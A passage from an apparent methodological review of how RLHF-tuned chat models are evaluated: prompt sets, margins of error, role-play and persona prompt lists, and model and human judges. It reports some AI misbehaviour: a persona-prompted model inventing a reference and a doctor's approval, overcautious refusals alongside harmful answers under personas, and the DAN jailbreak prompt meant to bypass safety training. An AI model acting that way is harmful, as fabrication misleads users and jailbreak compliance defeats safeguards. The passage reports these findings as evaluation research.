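Lin and colleagues are harsher about AlpacaEval. They point to prompts such as "What is the capital of Australia?", to more than 20 requests for recipes, and to the small shares of coding (6%) and mathematics (3%). More than half of the prompts are requests for information. But the coding and mathematics shares are close to those Chatterji and colleagues report for ChatGPT's users, so they are a weakness only if the target population is more technical. The better criticism is that the prompts are too simple. The developers themselves warn in the documentation of tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval* that the instructions may not represent advanced use.

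MT-Bench has 80 handwritten questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. In the standard version, a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer.

Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put requests to two models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 of these requests, removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities:

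- a specific request
- a need for domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- relevance to the real world

Li and colleagues discarded prompts that met fewer than six of the seven criteria and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. The selection cost about $500 and needed no human labelling.

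WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and a chatbot. Lin and colleagues dropped requests that were very short, very long, toxic, or not in English. They kept only the last conversation from each device and removed near-duplicates. Three language models rated the difficulty of each remaining task, and the researchers excluded those that all three rated easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks so that the mix of categories resembled the original data, and people reviewed the sample by hand. The average request in WildBench is 979 characters long, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard, 202 in MT-Bench and 165 in AlpacaEval.

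All four were still in use in 2026, in more than one version. AlpacaEval 2 keeps the 805 prompts and adds the length-controlled win rate. It also replaces the original opponent, OpenAI's Davinci003, with GPT-4 Turbo, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) both use AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v0.1, which has the original 500 prompts. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Chang and colleagues used v2.0 for Amazon's model, and *RSI Arena* (2026) uses it together with the second version of WildBench, from May 2024. Scores are not comparable between the two versions of Arena-Hard or between the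 two versions of AlpacaEval.

The choice of prompt set can determine whether preference training appears to help. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluates public checkpoints that an earlier study trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with various preference methods. On Arena-Hard v0.1, every checkpoint scored below the SFT model it started from. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, they did not all score below it. The Arena-Hard test also used a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference. Running the same judge on all three sets would help separate its effect from that of the prompts. *LSC-DPO* adopts AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as its main evaluations, but choosing test sets after seeing which of them favour preference training makes a favourable result more likely.

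### What filtering for hard prompts does

Benchmark developers filter for difficulty because easy prompts waste money. If both models correctly name the capital of Australia, the comparison doesn't show which is better, or the judge picks one for its tone. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing three pairs of models, including the pair of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, on prompts with different numbers of the seven qualities. The gap between the paired models' win rates grew with the number of qualities a prompt had.

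A win rate on filtered prompts measures the gap on hard requests, which may be much larger than the gap users experience. Suppose that hard requests make up 10% of the population, and that a model wins 70% of the time on them and 52% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 53.8%, but a benchmark of only hard prompts would give 70%.

The filter also changes which subjects the prompts cover. Lin and colleagues found that more than 57% of Arena-Hard consists of coding and debugging, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts. "Flirty Texting Strategies" was one of the topics that scored low. The filter would probably also have removed the question about tall, thin tomato seedlings because, although it is specific, practical and needs some knowledge of plants, it is not complex, creative or especially technical.

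It isn't clear whether filtering exaggerates or understates the effect of RLHF in particular. The three pairs in Li and colleagues' test differ in general ability, whereas RLHF may mostly improve how a model explains and arranges its answers. If so, its benefit could be largest on the easy requests that the filter removes. Amazon's recipe provides a little evidence on this question. Its RLHF stage gained about as much on the hard prompts as on creative writing when both gains are expressed on the rating scale.

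Li and colleagues also compared filtered prompts with unfiltered ones. They used their method to select 250 hard prompts from WildChat and drew another 250 from it at random. For each set, they calculated separability (how often two models' confidence intervals did not overlap) and rank correlation (how well the ranking of the models matched the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes, where 100% is a perfect match).

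| Measure | Hard prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 91.5% | 45.5% |

They take this as evidence that their filter works. But the random prompts still separated three-quarters of the model pairs with confidence, and the resulting ranking differed from the human voters' ranking, so noise can't be the main reason for the poor match. The order may really be different for everyday WildChat requests, or GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, may rely on something other than quality when both answers are adequate. The second explanation has some support, because random prompts from Chatbot Arena itself, the source of the human ranking, also did worse than the filtered ones. If it is right, representative prompts will need a better judge to give a representative result.

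WildBench is a compromise because its developers removed easy tasks but restored the mix of categories. In the formula, the shares are therefore roughly those of WildChat, while the effects are still those on harder requests. Other filters distort the sample in ways that are easier to overlook. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, but they took only those between 15 and 200 characters long and had ambiguous ones rewritten for clarity. Guessing what an unclear user wants is part of being helpful, and the rewritten requests can't measure it.

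Requiring answers that a program can check also filters the prompts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, keeps its requests as they came and leaves all the scoring to judges. It contrasts this with RealClawBench, which scores 281 real tasks automatically but could include only tasks that someone could write a check for.

A developer might go further and keep the prompts on which existing models' scores differed most. This would favour whatever happened to distinguish the older models, and some prompts would be kept only because of a lucky answer or an odd judgement. Arena-Hard does not do this, since it filters prompts by their content alone.

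Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe two conflicting aims for a test set: it should resemble real users' prompts, including their messy phrasing, and it should also test known weaknesses that ordinary requests rarely touch. They combine real prompts with ones written by experts and by models, and label each by subject, task and complexity. With these labels, an evaluator can report results for the real prompts separately or weight the results by each category's share in the target population.

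### How many prompts

Once the prompts come from the right population, their number determines the margin of error. If they are a random sample and there are no ties, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a measured win rate of 60%:

| Prompts | Example | 95% margin (points) |
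|---|---|---|
| 80 | The Vicuna set | ±10.7 |
| 153 | A small collection | ±7.8 |
| 200 | Part of AlpacaEval | ±6.8 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | ±4.3 |
| 805 | AlpacaEval | ±3.4 |
| 1,024 | WildBench | ±3.0 |

With 80 prompts, a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 71%, so the model may be no better than its opponent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

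Detecting a small improvement requires many prompts. If a model's true win rate against its opponent is 55%, an evaluator needs about 780 prompts, roughly the size of AlpacaEval, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model is better. If the true win rate is 52%, the evaluator needs about 4,900, more than any of the four sets contains.

Ties shrink the margin slightly. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, p(1 − p) in the formula becomes p(1 − p) − t/4. In the earlier example of a 62.5% win rate on 200 prompts with 30 ties, the margin is 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 if the formula ignores ties.

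Some published margins of error are 95% intervals, while others appear to be single standard errors. Ouyang and colleagues report 95% intervals, so the ±3 beside InstructGPT's 85% already includes the factor of 1.96. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) also labels its Arena-Hard intervals as 95%. Dubois and colleagues print ±1.7 beside most win rates near 50%, which matches a single standard error for 805 prompts, so the 95% margin would be about twice as large. In their human evaluation, a model trained with PPO won 55.1% of comparisons against Davinci003, and the SFT model it started from won 44.3%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so a gap of 10.8 is far too large to be luck. The same SFT model scored 3.6 points higher than another SFT model trained on five times as much data, a gap that could easily be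 luck.

Researchers sometimes use part of a set to save money. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the first 200 AlpacaEval prompts by ID number. This doubles the margin of error and may also change the mix of sources. If the file lists the five sources one after another, the first 200 prompts come from at most two of them, because the two smallest sources total 209 prompts. A random sample of 200 would have cost the same and roughly preserved the mix.

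A set can also have enough prompts and still fail to rank models if they all lose almost every comparison. In *RSI Arena*, eight of the ten models produced by AI agents scored between 3.3 and 5.9 on Arena-Hard v2. At a win rate of 5%, 500 prompts give a margin of error of about 2 points, so most of the differences among those eight could be chance. The prompts and the opponent were too hard for these models, though the set was probably large enough.

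Reweighting prompts to correct the mix makes the result less precise. Suppose an evaluator wants Arena-Hard v0.1 to reflect ChatGPT's traffic, with programming at 4.2%. The 285 or so coding prompts would then carry only 4.2% of the weight, so the other 215 would determine nearly the whole result. For a win rate of 60%, the margin of error would grow from 4.3 to 6.3 points. The reweighted set would still contain only hard prompts, and no weighting can restore types of requests that the filter removed entirely.

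### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula for the standard error assumes that each prompt provides separate information, but AlpacaEval's recipe requests don't. If RLHF has taught a model to set out recipes clearly, the model will tend to win on all of them, so the twentieth recipe adds little to what the first few showed.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If the prompts come in clusters of m similar ones, and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then

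design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

effective number of prompts = n / design effect

If 153 prompts fall into clusters of about five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the prompts are worth about 85 independent ones. The margin of error on a 60% win rate rises from 7.8 to 10.4 points, almost the same as with the 80 Vicuna prompts. The result depends heavily on the correlation, which is assumed here. At 0.05 the effective number of prompts would be about 128, and at 0.5 it would be 51.

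One cluster of similar prompts does little harm in a large set. If AlpacaEval has 20 recipe prompts with the same correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as four independent prompts, but this widens the margin for the whole set only from 3.4 to 3.5 points. The problem is serious when most prompts in a collection are variations on a few themes. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a numerical representation of prompts' meaning to measure how far they lie from the centre of their collection. The average distance was 0.50 for a collection of business prompts and 0.79 for Open Assistant, so the business prompts are much more alike. Similar prompts don't necessarily produce similar results, but their similarity is a reason to check whether they do.

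Developers can choose prompts in ways that limit how much correlation reduces the effective sample size. Arena-Hard takes only two prompts from each topic, so a correlation of 0.2 within topics would make its 500 prompts equivalent to about 417 independent ones. WildBench keeps one conversation per device. InstructGPT's developers removed prompts that shared a long opening, but allowed up to 200 prompts from one customer, and a customer building a single product may well send 200 versions of one request. Chatbot Arena's visitors also send many of the same prompts. When the site's operators removed the excess copies of common prompts, they removed about 8.6% of the votes, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024).

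Repeated judgements of one prompt also form a cluster. Arena-Hard has each pair of answers judged twice, once in each order, producing 1,000 judgements from 500 prompts. Treating these as 1,000 independent results would shrink the margin of error from 4.3 to 3.0 points, even though the repeated judgements add no information about other requests. The two turns of an MT-Bench question aren't independent either, because the second continues the same conversation.

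An evaluator can estimate the standard error without guessing the correlation. They group the prompts by topic, author or template, then draw whole groups at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculate the win rate for each draw. The spread of these win rates gives a standard error that accounts for similarity within groups. The method needs a few dozen groups to be reliable, so a collection with only six or seven themes can't support a precise estimate for requests in general, however many prompts it has on each theme.

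## Role-play and persona prompts as a test set

An evaluator who needs open-ended prompts can download a list of role-play prompts instead of collecting requests from users. Each prompt assigns the model a role, such as a travel guide or a computer terminal, and then gives it a task. People wrote these prompts to get better answers from chatbots, and researchers later began using them as test data. Such lists have the same problems as other prompt sets, and the roles also change some models' answers more than others'.

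### Awesome ChatGPT Prompts

Fatih Kadir Akın, a software developer, started the best-known list soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to prompts.chat's *The History of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, *awesome-chatgpt-prompts*, dates its creation on the code-sharing site GitHub to 5 December 2022. Anyone can contribute a prompt, and the prompts are in the public domain. The project, now called prompts.chat, had more than 143,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) by May 2026. Its history credits the "act as" pattern with dramatically improving ChatGPT's answers but includes no measurements.

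The version researchers have used contains 153 prompts, but the list has kept growing. Modified copies that the account dataset-rewriter uploaded to Hugging Face had 158 or 170 rows in late 2024 and about 200 in February 2025. Two papers that name the list without saying which version they used may therefore have tested on different prompts.

Ecosyste.ms lists a wide range of roles, including a chess player, a dietitian, a Morse code translator, the Buddha and a drunk person. The wording varies much less. The first 37 prompts in an early version of *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* all begin with "I want you to act", and 36 introduce the opening message with a phrase such as "My first request is". One contributor wrote 27 of the 37.

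### One prompt taken apart

The first prompt in the list has the model act as a Linux terminal, a program that takes typed commands and prints the results. The table lists it next to the travel guide prompt.

| Part | Linux terminal | Travel guide |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A Linux terminal | A travel guide |
| Plan for the session | The user will type commands | The user will give a location and sometimes a type of place |
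| Rules | Show only the terminal's output, in a single code block. Add no explanations. Type no commands without being told to. Treat text in curly brackets as plain English. | Suggest a place nearby, and similar places close to it |
| First request | pwd | Museums only, near Beyoğlu in Istanbul |

The command pwd prints the path of the current folder, so a good reply is a code block containing one line, such as /home/user. A program could check this format. To grade the travel guide's reply, a judge has to know which museums exist, how far they are from Beyoğlu, and whether they are worth visiting.

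Most of the list resembles the travel guide. Roughly sorted, 15 of the first 37 prompts ask for advice or teaching, 15 for writing or performance, and three for help with words and languages. The other four ask the model to imitate software, and they are the only ones where a program could check most of the reply. In one of these four, the user asks the model to act as a plagiarism checker but tells it that it "will only reply undetected in plagiarism checks", whatever sentence it receives. A model that follows this instruction exactly would be useless for finding plagiarism, so a judge has to decide whether to reward following the instruction or making a real attempt to check for plagiarism.

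### RLHF on a very small model

*Reverse Prompt Engineering*, a 2024 paper on recovering a prompt from a model's answers, uses the 153 prompts as one of its datasets and describes them as resembling the system prompts of real services. It doesn't matter much for recovering a prompt from answers whether the prompts represent what people ask.

In *Minimum Generative Pre-trained Transformer with Human Feedback*, a Stanford course project, Yanjia Li reproduced the InstructGPT recipe on GPT-2 Medium, a model with about 350 million parameters. Li split Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data in half, using one half for SFT and the other to train the reward model. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 67.8% of test pairs. For the PPO stage, Li reused the prompts from the SFT half, so the RLHF model had no advantage from seeing a wider range of prompts.

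Li then ran the original GPT-2, the SFT model and the RLHF model on all 153 act-as prompts. ChatGPT judged each pair of answers, with no ties allowed.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model against GPT-2 | 141 | 11 | 92.8% |
| RLHF model against GPT-2 | 147 | 6 | 96.1% |
| RLHF model against SFT model | 136 | 17 | 88.9% |

(The first row adds up to 152, so one judgement is missing.)

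The 95% margin of error on the 88.9% win rate is about 5 points if the prompts are independent. If they are so similar that they count as only 85 independent prompts, as in the earlier invented example, the margin is 6.7 points. Chance can't explain the result in either case. But the win rate is far higher than InstructGPT's 73.4% against its SFT model, which is surprising for such a small model trained on a single graphics card.

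The instructions that Li gave to the judge may explain part of it. They ask for the more helpful, truthful and harmless answer, and they add that a better answer is usually less repetitive and fits well in a dialogue. Three worked examples follow:

- In the first, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. The SFT model's answer loses to the RLHF model's answer.
- In the second, someone asks about places to visit in China. The RLHF model's answer faces one from the original GPT-2. The example marks GPT-2's answer as the better one, but the explanation below it says the opposite.
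- The third uses the Linux terminal prompt from the test set. One answer is two lines of nonsense, and the other is a paragraph explaining what pwd does. The example marks the explanation as better.

So the judge saw two of the RLHF model's answers before the test, and the explanation presented both as preferable. This could have taught the judge to favour that model's style. The third example also rewards an answer that breaks the user's main rule, to print only the terminal output. The choice is reasonable because both answers failed, but it shows that the judge was selecting for answers that read like dialogue. All three examples also mark B as correct, and Li doesn't report swapping the order of the answers.

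The RLHF answers in those examples look better than they are. The answer about China is long and neatly laid out, but it lists the Great Wall twice and overstates its age by well over a thousand years, giving it as 4,000. The answer about stealing starts with disapproval and then suggests walking out without paying.

The three win rates are also hard to reconcile. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds from the first and third rows should multiply, and 12.8 times 8 gives about 103 to 1. The RLHF model should therefore have lost to GPT-2 only once or twice in 153 comparisons, but it lost six times. A judge that picked the wrong answer at random on a few percent of prompts would produce this pattern, because no model could then win much more than 96% of the time.

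Li concludes that RLHF made the small model more helpful and less harmful. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that RLHF made the model's answers look much more like a helpful assistant's to ChatGPT, on prompts unlike those in the model's training data. Using such prompts is a strength of the experiment, because HH-RLHF consists of ordinary dialogues and the model had to apply its training to a new kind of request.

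### Three tests that people confuse

Li gave act-as prompts to general assistants and asked which answer was better. Two other common tests involve personas but measure different things.

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Act-as list | The model | Which answer is better |
| Character-fidelity benchmark | The model | How well the answer fits the character |
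| Paired persona test | Whether the prompt contains a persona | Accuracy, depth, rule-following and so on |

RoleLLM, CharacterEval (in Chinese) and PersonaGym are character-fidelity benchmarks. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mainly measuring whether a model behaves consistently with a given identity. RoleLLM's test set, RoleBench, includes the hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the office manager Michael Scott. Some of its questions are about events in the character's story, and others are about expertise the character should have. It also has general instructions unrelated to any character, such as converting a decimal number to binary.

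A high fidelity score doesn't mean that the answer is useful. RoleBench includes HAL 9000, the spaceship computer whose catchphrase is "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." A model that plays HAL perfectly may refuse to help. For this reason, *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of judging instructions. For questions about the character, the judge was told to put consistency with the character first, even if the other answer was more elaborate. For general instructions, it was told to put accuracy first and use consistency to choose between answers that were about equally accurate. The judge could therefore pick a different winner from the same pair of answers, depending on which instructions it was given.

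An RLHF model could therefore score higher than its SFT model on an act-as list and lower on RoleBench, with both results correct. If RLHF taught a model to be polite and well organised in every role, the model would probably play the travel guide better and Gaston worse.

### The same task with and without a persona

Ji and colleagues tested how a persona affects an answer. They searched two collections of real conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for requests in which a user gave the model a role and then a task. They turned each request into two prompts that differed only in whether they included the role, and discarded tasks that made no sense without it. They then gave both prompts the same set of one to three checkable rules, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase.

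One user wanted a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that would find German mentions of a 13th-month salary. The added rule forbade commas. Without a persona, the model gave only the expression and passed. When the user asked it to answer as an analyst, the model added an introduction and notes, including one stating that the expression had no commas, as instructed. The full answer contained four commas.

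A program checked the rules, and an answer counted as correct only if it satisfied all of them. For the other criteria, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions for each task, working from the version without the persona so that the questions wouldn't favour either answer. Qwen3.5-397B then judged both answers against these questions. The researchers converted the share of questions passed into a score from 1 to 5, so a one-point gain means passing 25 percentage points more of the questions. The table gives the results for about 1,340 pairs per model. Expert depth includes setting priorities, noticing trade-offs and handling unusual cases.

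| Model | Rules followed, no persona | Rules followed, persona | Expert depth, no persona | Expert depth, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
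| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Every model followed the rules 17 to 30 percentage points less often under a persona. Compliance fell most for rules that limit the body of the answer, such as forbidden words and length, and less for rules about titles and section labels. Expert depth rose clearly in six models and hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. A separate score for whether the answer was complete and usable rose in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by 0.24.

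Longer answers account for much, but not all, of the gain in depth. Across the four Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points, but it fell to 0.46 among pairs of similar length and to 0.36 after a statistical adjustment for length. The loss in rule-following barely changed after a similar adjustment, so it isn't a side effect of writing more.

Personas also led models to add more unsupported details, such as statistics and the names of institutions. The average change in scores on this criterion was small and disappeared after adjustment for length. But in direct comparisons, available for six models, the judge preferred the persona answer on this criterion only 22% to 36% of the time. In one extreme case, a model refused to write a medical case study without a persona. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed one, and later in the conversation it added a made-up reference and an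 approval signature from a made-up doctor.

Because Qwen3.5-397B had judged its own answers as well as the other models', the researchers had three more models rescore 200 of the pairs it had scored. All four judges' scores showed a gain in completeness, of 0.49 to 0.63. The gain in depth varied more, from 0.37 under Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.05 under Claude Opus 4.8. For factual correctness, two judges' scores showed a small gain and two showed a small loss.

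When Qwen3.5-397B rescored the 200 pairs, it gave its own persona answers an advantage in depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 on the full set. The difference is several times what random sampling would produce, so the 200 pairs probably weren't typical. That makes them weak evidence about the size of the effect, though they are still useful for comparing the judges.

Qwen3.5-397B also played the user in the conversations that followed each first prompt, and it had access to the persona in both versions. Its messages could have hinted at the role even in the version meant to have none, which would probably make the measured differences too small.

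Disagreement about correctness fits earlier research on personas and accuracy. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested ready-made personas on multiple-choice questions. Ji and colleagues summarise the effects on accuracy as small and hard to predict. A role seems to change what an answer includes and how it is arranged more than how accurate it is. A judge who picks an overall winner will see the added detail but may miss that the answer broke a rule.

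### After the first reply

Most act-as prompts set up a conversation, but a prompt set normally tests only the first reply. In the Linux terminal prompt, for example, the user says that more commands will follow, and in the mock interview prompt, the model is supposed to ask one question at a time.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested how well seven models kept up a persona over more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models played eight characters from RoleBench in two kinds of conversation. In one, a simulated interviewer asked the character about its life. In the other, the user made everyday requests taken from a collection of real ones, such as a recipe for shortbread or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, including the start, and added test questions after each cut. This let them measure the effect of conversation length without generating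 a new conversation for every question.

The models gradually dropped the character and went back to answering as they would without a persona, though their answers stayed coherent. They dropped it faster when the user made everyday requests. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept the character better, but even the largest lost some of it.

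At first, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than the same models without one. In the interview conversations, this gap closed as the models stayed in character less. On IFBench, which tests exact instructions, the models with a persona still did worse in most rounds. Like Ji and colleagues' results, this suggests that playing a role makes models worse at following instructions, although these personas were fictional characters rather than professions.

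Personas also affected safety. Early in the conversations, models playing a character were more likely both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone when asked at the start, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds.

A first reply to an act-as prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the conversation. RLHF may make the problem worse, because the ordinary behaviour that models return to comes partly from such training. The study didn't compare checkpoints, so it can't show whether a model returns to that behaviour sooner after RLHF.

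### How well judges agree about personas

Both studies checked their model judges against people. Ji and colleagues had three people answer the same yes-or-no questions as the judge for 100 pairs, without knowing which response had the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had one of their own researchers rate 50 items of each type. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

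| What the judge assessed | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | Luz de Araujo | 0.96 |
| Whether the answer reflects the assigned role's perspective | Ji | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Expert depth | Ji | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Unsupported details | Ji | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Suitable tone and genre | Ji | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Better answer to a question about the character | Luz de Araujo | 0.44 |
| Steady style across turns | Ji | 0.06 to 0.51 |
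| Better answer to a general instruction | Luz de Araujo | 0.12 |

The last row comes closest to what a win rate measures, and its agreement is almost the lowest in the table, with the judge and the researcher choosing the same answer 58% of the time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues explain that both answers were often equally good or equally bad, so a forced choice was close to arbitrary. This is plausible, and a reason to allow ties. The figure is also imprecise because there were only 50 items, and picking the better of two answers is a different task from answering a yes-or-no question about one.

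The high figure for the role's perspective is encouraging for character-fidelity benchmarks. Ji and colleagues suggest that the persona gives judges something explicit to compare the answer with. Judges have no such reference for judging tone, and the people in the study didn't agree with one another about it either.

### The case for persona prompts

An act-as prompt gives the model several instructions at once. The Linux terminal prompt has at least four rules besides the request itself, and a model that ignores any of them fails in a way that matters to the user. Simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, don't test whether a model can follow several rules together. But a judge may overlook the rules, as the third example in Li's instructions demonstrates, so the evaluator has to check them separately, with a program where possible. Eight of the first 37 prompts in the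 list forbid explanations, and a judge could decide whether a response contains one much more reliably than it could pick an overall winner.

The format also resembles a common way of building products on language models, in which a company gives the model a role and some rules to apply to whatever the customer writes. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* compares the format to system messages. The list usually supplies only one request per role and puts everything in the user's message, so an evaluator testing such products would do better to put the role in the system message and follow it with varied customer requests.

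Supporters can also point out that these prompts clearly separate base models from tuned ones. Li's SFT model beat the original GPT-2 on 93% of them. This makes them a useful check of whether a new training pipeline works at all. But the check is easy to pass, since InstructGPT beat its base model 85% of the time on ordinary customer requests. It's also of little use for measuring the effect of RLHF, because SFT alone is enough to produce the difference.

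Whether usage justifies a role-play test depends on the platform. Games and role-play made up only 0.4% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, reported in a December 2025 usage study that role-play accounted for about half of the text that open-weight models handled on its service. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts messages and the second counts text, and role-play sessions tend to be long. Still, a developer whose users mostly write interactive fiction needs a role-play test. It should be a character-fidelity benchmark with long conversations, since a prompt list full of career counsellors and travel guides contains little interactive fiction.

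### The case against them

Critics who say that the lists cover too little are only partly right about the subjects. Advice, teaching and writing make up most of the first 37 prompts, and practical guidance and writing also made up just over half of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025. But the list has few plain requests for information, which were almost a quarter of those messages. Of the first 37 prompts, only the etymologist's question about the word "pizza" is clearly one. None of the 37 includes a document, a long draft or an earlier exchange. An evaluator can fill these gaps by adding prompts from elsewhere, and should report the results for the act-as prompts separately.

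The shared template is harder to fix. If RLHF teaches a model to handle "My first request is" well, the evaluator will count one improvement as 153 separate ones. Resampling by contributor works badly because one person wrote so many of the prompts. Rewriting each prompt as an ordinary request and running both versions would show whether the gain depends on the template.

The prompts have also been public since December 2022, so developers could have trained on them. According to prompts.chat, researchers and developers use the dataset for training and fine-tuning, and Ecosyste.ms lists an app that generates new prompts after training on it. If the base model was trained on the prompts, the SFT and RLHF models share that advantage, and much of it cancels out when the two are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the prompts were added only at the RLHF stage. Li's experiment is unusually safe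 from this problem because both GPT-2 and HH-RLHF are older than the list, whereas all recent models are newer.

Few of the prompts have checkable answers, which is fine in a test of open-ended quality, but several also lack the information needed for a good answer. They omit the master's thesis that the writing tutor is asked to help edit, the CV for the recruiter, the lyrics for the composer, a description of the match for the football commentator, and any details about the couple for the relationship coach. In a real conversation, the best reply would often be a short question, but in a test of single replies, a page of general advice may well win, which would penalize a model that had learned to ask first. An evaluator could supply the missing material or remove these prompts.

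The most serious objection is that a role changes what the test measures. In Ji and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-397B followed the added rules 6.1 points more often than GPT-5.4 when neither had a persona, but 2.7 points less often when both did. The tasks and rules were the same, and the programs that checked them made no allowance for the persona. An evaluator who used only the persona prompts would have missed Qwen3.5-397B's advantage.

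Some roles also make it unclear what a good answer is. Ecosyste.ms lists an "Unconstrained AI model DAN" among the entries in Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a well-known attempt to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. RLHF developers usually want a model to resist this, but a judge who rewards playing the role would mark resistance as a failure. Excluding such prompts from the quality score and using them in a separate safety test solves the problem.

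### Which claims about RLHF they can support

A persona set can show that a tuned model behaves like an assistant and its base model doesn't. It can also show that a gain from RLHF extends to an unfamiliar style of prompt, if the training data contained nothing similar. If the prompts include rules that a program can check, the set can show whether RLHF made the model better at following several instructions at once. If a named judge prefers the RLHF model on most of the prompts, that is evidence about this judge's preferences for this kind of request.

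With 153 prompts, however, the set can detect only large differences. An evaluator needs a measured win rate of about 58% to rule out a tie between the models at the usual 95% confidence level, or 61% if the prompts are equivalent to only 85 independent ones. Many worthwhile improvements between model versions are smaller than that.

A win rate on role-play and persona prompts can't show that RLHF made a model more accurate, because a persona encourages detail that the judge may not check. It also can't show that the model would stay in its role for a whole conversation, or how much RLHF improves responses for ordinary users, most of whom don't begin by assigning a role.

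To learn whether RLHF helps with the tasks themselves or with playing the role, an evaluator can borrow Ji and colleagues' design and run both the SFT model and the RLHF model on each task, with and without the persona. The part of the gain that depends on the persona is

persona-dependent gain = (Rₚ − Sₚ) − (R₀ − S₀)

where R and S are the scores of the RLHF and SFT models, the subscript p marks the prompts with a persona, and 0 marks those without. If the result is near zero, the persona prompts gave about the same answer as plain ones would have. The rule-following scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B can serve as an illustration, with GPT-5.4 in the place of the RLHF model: (58.3 − 55.6) − (78.4 − 84.5) comes to 8.8 points. A difference that large between an SFT model and its RLHF successor would mean that the persona prompts had measured something quite different from the effect of RLHF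 on the same tasks in plain form.

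## People as judges

Developers usually treat human judgement as the standard for open-ended requests, and researchers test model judges by how often they agree with people. But when people compare two models' answers, the result depends on who the judges are, what the evaluator tells them and how much time they get. Their judgements also reflect only the strengths and flaws they notice.

### Running a comparison

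The evaluator first recruits judges. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers, and the researchers looked for people whose choices matched the researchers' own about 75% of the time or more. They also graded the candidates' replies to sensitive requests and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Selecting people this way makes the judgements more consistent, but also makes them reflect the researchers' taste.

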